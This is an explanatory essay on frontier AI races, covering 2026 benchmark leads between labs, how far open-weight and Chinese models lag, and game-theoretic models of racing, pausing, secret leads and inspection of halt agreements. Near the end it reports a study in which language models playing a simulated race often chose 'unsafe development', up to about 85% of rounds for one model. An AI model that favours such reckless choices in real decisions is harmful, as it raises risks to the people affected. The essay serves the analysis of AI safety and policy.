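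On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the earlier trend. Ethan Mollick (2026), who had used the model before its launch, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* on the day of its release that competing models from OpenAI and Google were "inevitable". By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched its score, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described the two as the top models on the index.

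After Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI closed the five-point gap in about a week. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated that OpenAI's scores were rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining five points would take about four months. OpenAI's next model was presumably almost ready when Fable 5.2 came out, so a gap between public models can be a poor guide to how far apart the companies are.

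### When rankings disagree

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a different index, which sometimes shows a larger or smaller lead than Epoch's. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 almost five points ahead of any other company's best model. On the Epoch index, Fable 5 was only one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as the news site ProPakistani reported. The indexes use different scales, but the first result looks like a clear lead and the second like a tie. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index while only selected users had access to it.

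A lead can also disappear when testers update an index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that many comparisons showed Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra by 66 to 61 on Artificial Analysis's index. Those scores came from an old version of the index, and both models scored 53 on the current one.

Which company leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that in late November GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of economically valuable work but did badly at software engineering. A company can therefore be behind overall and still lead in a market that matters to its customers.

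### How far behind the followers are

The leading American developers sell access to their best models but do not publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Other developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run their models. Epoch AI found that these open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

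Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, trailed by an average of 7 months through December 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

In July 2026, some observers thought that China had caught up. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, Kimi-K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only a week old, on 19. But scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, and that none tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics in depth. Broader measures still showed a gap:

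| Follower | Period | Lag behind the leaders (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average |
| Kimi-K3, Epoch index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi-K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

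Part of this variation comes from the gaps between releases. Kimi-K3's estimated score fell between those of two earlier American models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. On July 16 it was therefore 5.3 or 4.4 months behind, depending on which of the two counts as its equal. Fitting a smooth line to each country's scores and measuring the distance between the lines gives 6.1 months, but smooth lines can hide a sudden jump by the follower.

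The length of the lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these estimates. This gave the figure of four months. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

Kimi-K3 looks so close on Artificial Analysis's index because of the benchmarks that index uses. It gave 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. These tests are public, and developers can train models to do well on them. The Epoch index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. scaling01 concluded that the Epoch index is the better measure of general ability, while Artificial Analysis's index reflects everyday usefulness.

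These figures all measure the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, and that can take much longer. In July 2026, scaling01 projected from trend lines that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. The forecast assumes that past trends continue, so a new idea or a change in export rules could make it wrong.

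### What developers keep to themselves

Mythos Preview also shows how much of a lead can stay hidden. Anthropic's employees had access to it from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected partners. The public did not get access to a similar model, Fable 5, until June 9.

scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161. On February 24, the best public model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 157. Anthropic may therefore have had the best model in the world for up to 15 weeks while public rankings put Google and then OpenAI in front. The comparison is uncertain, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April, and Google and OpenAI may have had better models of their own in private.

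Developers have continued to hold models back. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could not evaluate it (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*). Google's partners could use Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before everyone else. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it reserved a version with fewer safeguards for vetted groups (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). That same month, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*).

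Public data can make a lead look shorter or longer than it is, because companies take different amounts of time to release their models. A company that tests its best model for months before releasing it looks less advanced than it is, and a rival with a worse model can seem to be ahead because it releases more quickly.

### Do the conditions for preemption hold?

In the head-start model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the follower quits because it can never pass the leader, but AI developers can pass each other. Google passed OpenAI three times in the table above, and Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 after two years without it. New methods make this possible. Scores on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI developed this method first and led the index for most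 of the next year.

Developers learn about each other's work with a delay. They can test a rival's model as soon as it comes out, but they may not know what the rival is using internally. With Mythos Preview, that delay was at least six weeks. In Fudenberg and colleagues' patent-race model with an information lag, a follower quits if it is more than one lag behind. Open-weight developers are about four months behind and have not quit. The Mythos Preview delay was too short to explain why they continue, so they must have other reasons.

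One reason may be that the market is not a natural monopoly and has room for several companies. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models near the top, and customers had reasons to choose different ones because the models differed in strengths and cost. In September, Le Recul found that Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list price, but the same task cost twice as much on one as on the other. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* described Claude Opus 5 as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, so even a single company may sell several models at once.

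The number of competitors does not prove that they are all profitable. Investors may be funding losses in the hope that other companies will quit first. If investors in every company are doing this, the race could still be a natural monopoly.

The lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen by a factor of 13 each year over the past five years, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. At that rate, the cost falls by more than half in four months, the average lag of open-weight models. A leader therefore has only a short time to charge high prices for a given level of ability before others can offer it for much less. This limits the value of a small lead and gives the leader a reason to keep working.

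### Who quits and who stays

The leader must also be able to pay for a sprint if challenged, and the follower must be able to keep paying for research while behind. Some followers gave up. Inflection AI, an American start-up, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model that, by its own account, came close to GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training computation. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. In early 2025, the Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models and concentrated on smaller ones and their applications.

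Meta fell much farther behind but stayed in the race. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 on the Epoch index, about 11 points below the best public model. A year later, its Muse Spark scored 155, less than three points below the best public model.

If a small lead were enough to make followers quit, Meta should have given up before Inflection did. The difference is easier to explain by funding, since Meta had large advertising profits while Inflection and 01.AI depended on investors. This fits Osborne's example in which a player with too little money cannot defend its position. Three companies are too few to prove that funding made the difference, though, and investors might have supported Inflection for longer if it had been leading.

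Like the industry studies, this record omits companies that never entered. The quick turnover at the top therefore shows only that a small lead did not drive out every rival.

### Is there a final prize?

In the head-start model, the race ends when one firm wins the patent. So far, frontier AI has worked more like the successive patents in Vickers's last chapter, with each new AI model earning money until a better one replaces it. A developer in second place can still sell its model, and the developer gets another chance to take the lead a few weeks later.

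Some people argue that the first country or company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, could gain enough power to control everyone else. If so, the earlier models would be stages in a race for that one prize, and a small lead near the end could matter more than any lead so far.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A leader at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, even though no single step between levels would give it that power. If so, a developer that reached AGI a few months early would gain very little unless it could extend its lead.

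They also argue that nobody is currently racing to AGI. In a real race, they would expect governments to spend much more on the most advanced systems, researchers to stop moving between competing companies and countries, and developers to stop publishing their models' parameters. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found little evidence that China was trying to reach AGI first.

Much of the disagreement comes from how "race" is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing to AGI if its main aim in developing AI is to get there before anyone else. A patent race requires only a prize and an advantage from past progress, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can be racing for customers even if no government is racing for AGI. Open-weight releases are also weaker evidence against a race than they seem, because a company that is behind can publish its model to attract users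 or reduce the leader's profits.

### Could leads soon become longer?

The best reason to expect longer leads is that developers now use AI to do AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public because it might help other developers speed up.

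Faster research doesn't necessarily make a lead longer. Suppose two developers improve at 14 points a year and the follower is four months behind, or 4.7 points. When a developer's models reach a certain level, they help with research and double its pace. The leader reaches that level first. What happens next depends on when the follower speeds up:

| When the follower speeds up | Gap after one year (points) | Gap after one year (months) |
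|---|---|---|
| Two months after the leader, by using the leader's public models | 7 | 3 |
| Four months after the leader, when its own models reach the same level | 9.3 | 4 |
| Not within the year | 18.7 | 8 |

If both developers speed up at the same level of ability, the follower stays four months behind, although each month now represents twice as much progress. If the leader sells its new tools, the lead shrinks, because the follower can use them before reaching that level itself. The lead grows in months only if the follower cannot get the same benefit when it reaches the same level, perhaps because it has too few chips to run enough AI researchers. As in the learning model, the effect on the lead depends on how much of the gain the leader can keep to itself.

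In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the increase at Anthropic is a new effect, pointing out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both may have gained from the same new training methods for reasoning models, with Anthropic adopting them later. In that case, the follower eventually got the same benefit as the leader and then caught up.

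The index alone cannot show which explanation is right, because Anthropic's scores would rise faster under either one. METR's explanation is more persuasive because METR had information about how Anthropic does its research. But METR's study did not measure how quickly Anthropic's rivals were improving, so Anthropic's faster pace does not show that its lead will last. Bogaart and colleagues also cautioned that Fable 5.2's high score is only one data point.

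Computing power is another possible source of longer leads. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If AI systems do the research, a country with more chips can run more of them. Smuggling reduces the gap a little. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

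Followers with less computing power have not fallen far behind so far, because repeating an advance takes less computation than making it first. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148, two points below GPT-5, which had been released less than six months earlier. It scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which may have used more than 80 times as much computation. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but the differences are so large that they would remain even if the estimates were far off.

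Followers can also learn directly from a leader's models through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this with its models, although nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments could steal a leader's model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a scale from one to five, and stopping a determined, well-funded government would require a five. Researchers who change jobs can also take knowledge to a competitor.

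A leader can block some of these routes more easily than others. A developer that keeps its best model private prevents distillation but also gives up most of the income from selling it. Better security might stop theft, but it would not stop a rival from having the same idea or hiring the people who had it.

Similar companies also tend to make progress at about the same time. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that beat the previous record on the Epoch index. Their September releases were two days apart, and in November OpenAI matched Anthropic in about a week. The companies may have timed these releases in response to each other, but they could do so only because they had models of similar ability ready. If one developer started to get ahead by using its best models only for its own research, its public releases might not show this lead for months.

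## What a lead does when the technology is dangerous

The loser of a patent race loses the prize and the money it spent. If progress can also cause a disaster that harms every competitor, a firm that hurries endangers its rivals as well as itself. The follower may then want the race to end even if it stays behind, and the leader has to choose whether to use its lead to win sooner or to slow down.

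Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, each AI developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of arriving first weakens its incentive to be careful. The developers decide only once, like the firms in Loury's model, so they cannot react when a rival pulls ahead or slows down. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper on preemption, and Andrew Koh include such reactions in two models from 2026.

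### When firms can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. While the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies, is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends on how far the frontier has gone and never falls as it advances. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and each keeps earning money from what it has built. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

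Suppose the rival has already stopped. If another week of development would raise the remaining firm's profit by 2% and bring a 1% chance of losing everything, the firm continues. It stops when the two percentages are equal. Let g(x, y) be the rate at which further development raises the profit of a firm at level x, as a proportion of that profit, when its rival has stopped at level y. Let λ(x) be the hazard rate. In every equilibrium, the frontier ends between two levels:

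- a floor where g(x, 0) = λ(x), which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started;
- a ceiling where g(x, x) = λ(x), which is where a firm would stop if it were level with a rival that had just stopped.

In one of their examples, a one-year lead gives a firm 73% of the market, and a firm's profit grows at a yearly rate of 0.3 plus its rival's market share. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and rises by about half with each year of progress. Their equations then give:

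| Rival's position | Where the remaining firm stops (years of progress) | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Never started | 1.9 | 44% |
| Stopped after one year | 2.3 | 54% |
| Level until the ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The remaining firm stops sooner if its rival stopped farther back, because it has fewer customers left to win. Epsilon-preemption would therefore make this race safer. If the follower never entered because the leader had a tiny head start, the chance of disaster would be 44% instead of 78%.

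The firms never pass the ceiling because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The first firm to stop therefore gives up nothing. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will notice, and the last one left is itself better off stopping.

### Slow news and distrust

Suppose instead that a firm learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a random delay. In another example, the hazard rate is λ = 1 a year and the discount rate is r = 0.1. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of a = 0.5 a year, and its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate of b = 0.25. If each firm learned of the other's decision instantly, both would stop at once, and each firm's future profits would be worth ten years of its present profit. Racing until disaster strikes is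 worth only 1.2 years of present profit.

A firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices. If the average delay is longer than

(λ − a + b) / (ra),

there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Here the limit is 15 years. It is so long because safety is worth much more than racing, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time makes stopping worthwhile. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year, the limit would be seven years. A more dangerous technology therefore makes restraint easier.

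With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends the race eventually, but each firm would rather stop second. Suppose the average delay is one month. Stopping first is worth 9.1 years of profit. If the rival has just stopped, a firm that keeps racing until it hears the news can expect 9.6. But while both firms race, each loses about 7.5 years of profit per year, so only about 26 days of both firms racing would cancel out the advantage of stopping second.

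Fast news also ended the competition sooner in the 1983 model, but for a different reason. In that model the firms watched each other's progress, and fast news made the follower quit while the leader carried on. In the 2026 model, each firm watches whether the other is holding back. When news arrives quickly, a firm can stop without falling far behind, so its rival's speed no longer forces it to continue.

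Faster news does not always help if firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider rivals that may be of a type that never stops. In the same example, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What two firms that are willing to stop will do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Either stop together at the outset or race until disaster, depending on the equilibrium |
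| 7 to 28 months | Race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Possibly race until disaster, but with a limited probability (at most 38% if the delay is one month) |

When news travels slowly, a firm gains little by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so the two can stop at the same time. Somewhat faster news reduces the disadvantage of waiting enough that this arrangement fails. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow is worthwhile only when news is faster still. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 5%, even instant news cannot prevent a race to disaster.

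### A lead built in secret

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, drops the rule that stopping is permanent. Firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the frontier is ahead of safety research, so a technology that is already too advanced stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up.

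In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead if safety research is not too far behind. It pauses or slows to the pace of safety research while the follower continues at full speed. Once the follower and safety research have both caught up, the two firms advance at the pace of safety research. The follower's progress adds no danger while it is behind, and if it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait.

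This arrangement is harder to maintain if firms build models long before they deploy them and neither can see the other's unreleased work. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. A firm that secretly races for a year then gets half a year of full-speed work ahead of a rival that has kept to the slower pace. In general, if L is the lag and g is the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed, the secret lead is

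L(1 − g).

The rival can then race too, but it has the same top speed and cannot close the gap.

How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. Suppose the hazard rate is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.45, and the discount rate is 0.1. The equations then give:

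| Hazard rate ahead of safety research (per year) | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to the slower pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | They cannot at any lag |
| 0.03 | 3.5 months |
| 0.05 | 16 months |
| 0.10 | 3.8 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

A longer lag weakens restraint only at moderate levels of risk, because both firms race anyway if the risk is very low, and neither gains by cheating if it is high enough. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so early disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking research inside companies before they release their models.

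### The prize, the number of labs and shared findings

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much competition speeds up several AI labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to improving its models. The period studied begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. One lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of every lab.

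Delay gives safety research more time. Let V be the reduction in accumulated hazard from one more month of delay, counted across all the labs. A common rule chosen to maximize the labs' joint profit would accept the delay if V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. A lab that chooses for itself accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is the effect of a one-month head start on the logarithm of a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second comes from the chance to take the prize from the others. In the main example, with three labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% for the common rule.

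The example starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs at full speed take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then set κ so that the labs would choose the assumed speed. The other rows show what happens when the assumptions change:

| Labs | Effect of a one-year head start on the odds against a rival | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
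|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 3 | 6 times | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 2 | 2.5 times | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 4 or 5 | 2.5 times | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | Irrelevant | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The more a head start improves a lab's odds, the faster all the labs go. Adding labs also speeds them up if, as assumed in the table, each lab accounts for a smaller part of the total danger when there are more of them. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, an extra competitor can make the others slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, with up to five labs.

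If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would take into account all the danger its work created. Real open releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and help foreign competitors.

The labs in this model choose their speed once and never quit, so a lead cannot discourage anyone. If all but one dropped out, as the follower does in the head-start model, Gan's formula would reduce to V ≥ r, the same condition as under the common rule. The model therefore applies when a lead is valuable but rivals keep competing, and it could greatly overstate the danger if a lead made them give up.

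### How long a leader could halt

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a leading country could stop developing AI and stay ahead. This catch-up time can be longer than the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two are equal if the follower does all its own research at a constant speed. If it also learns from the leader, catching up takes longer than the calendar lag, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes.

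Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's own research speed and δ the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Just before the halt, a follower that is keeping pace with the leader has a calendar lag of

G / (a + δG).

After the halt, it catches up in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

For a calendar lag of six months, this gives:

| Share of the follower's progress that came from copying before the halt | Catch-up time (months) |
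|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 50% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12 |
| 94% | 18 |

Gan's main scenario assumes a six-month lag, close to the seven-month average for Chinese models through 2025, and a 12-month catch-up time. Both assumptions come from the AI Futures Project. In the model, they imply that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. If followers copy less than that, a leader has less time.

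A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead indefinitely if it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the scenario, this would take less than 1% of the leader's computing power. The lead would still shrink, leaving less time for a complete halt later.

If both countries halt, the gap stays the same, but the protection it gives declines. Both keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed research would progress faster than before. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader from the start would need 4.4 months.

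Inspectors would therefore have to work harder as the pause went on. In an illustrative game, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 if its rival catches it and both race. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection before catch-up is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, the inspections needed to reach 32% become more expensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspections would extend that limit to 32 months. Doubling it would make them cost more than the agreement is worth from the start.

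### Do followers take more risks?

A lead that gives the leader time may also tempt the follower to gamble, as it does in Liu's model until the gap becomes too large. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this behavior in people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of the 471 participants they recruited online, 340 finished the experiment.

The participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could lose everything it had earned. The chance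 of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, a search for patterns the researchers had not specified in advance.

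That analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence about position was much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step of a lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for players' first choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that did not. A simpler analysis, which assumed that position mattered equally whatever the players had just done, found that leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

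The rules also gave followers a reason to take risks. Only a player that won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player that expected to lose had little to fear from an unsafe choice. A setback also hurt only the player that had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how followers behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers also ran races with three to five players, in which some prompts described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The table shows how often players in each position chose unsafe development:

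| Model and description of the executive | Leader or tied for the lead | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, low appetite for risk | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium appetite for risk | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, high appetite for risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

When the prompt didn't describe its appetite for risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. When one sentence in the prompt gave it a medium or high appetite for risk, it took more when it was ahead. GPT-5.4-nano took about the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

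The models may not always have tracked their positions in the race correctly, which a player must do to respond sensibly to being behind. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 97% of questions about the game's rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They tested no other model this thoroughly, and larger ones may do better.

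### Does a large lead make the race safer?

A follower can be dangerous even if it doesn't gamble, and the evidence that followers do gamble is weak. In the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, only frontier technology creates danger, so a follower's work is harmless until it catches up. In Gan's model of two countries, each country's technology can cause a catastrophe, and the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The follower therefore adds to the danger even at its ordinary pace.

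The argument that a lead gives the leader time is stronger, because a follower does need time to catch up with a leader that halts. But the leader must also want to use that time for safety, and in Gan's model of competing labs, the prize gives each lab a reason to hurry instead. Gan also found that some rules that slow the leader late in the period reduce the danger from its own AI but increase the total danger, because the follower can catch up when both systems are already very capable.

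If the leading country in Gan's scenario pauses for 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. This assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defense. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if the follower carries on until it finishes too. A lead may give one country time to make its own AI safe, but someone also has to make the follower's AI safe. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader's safety research, and in Gan's example inspections would then remain affordable for 25.5 months instead of 19.
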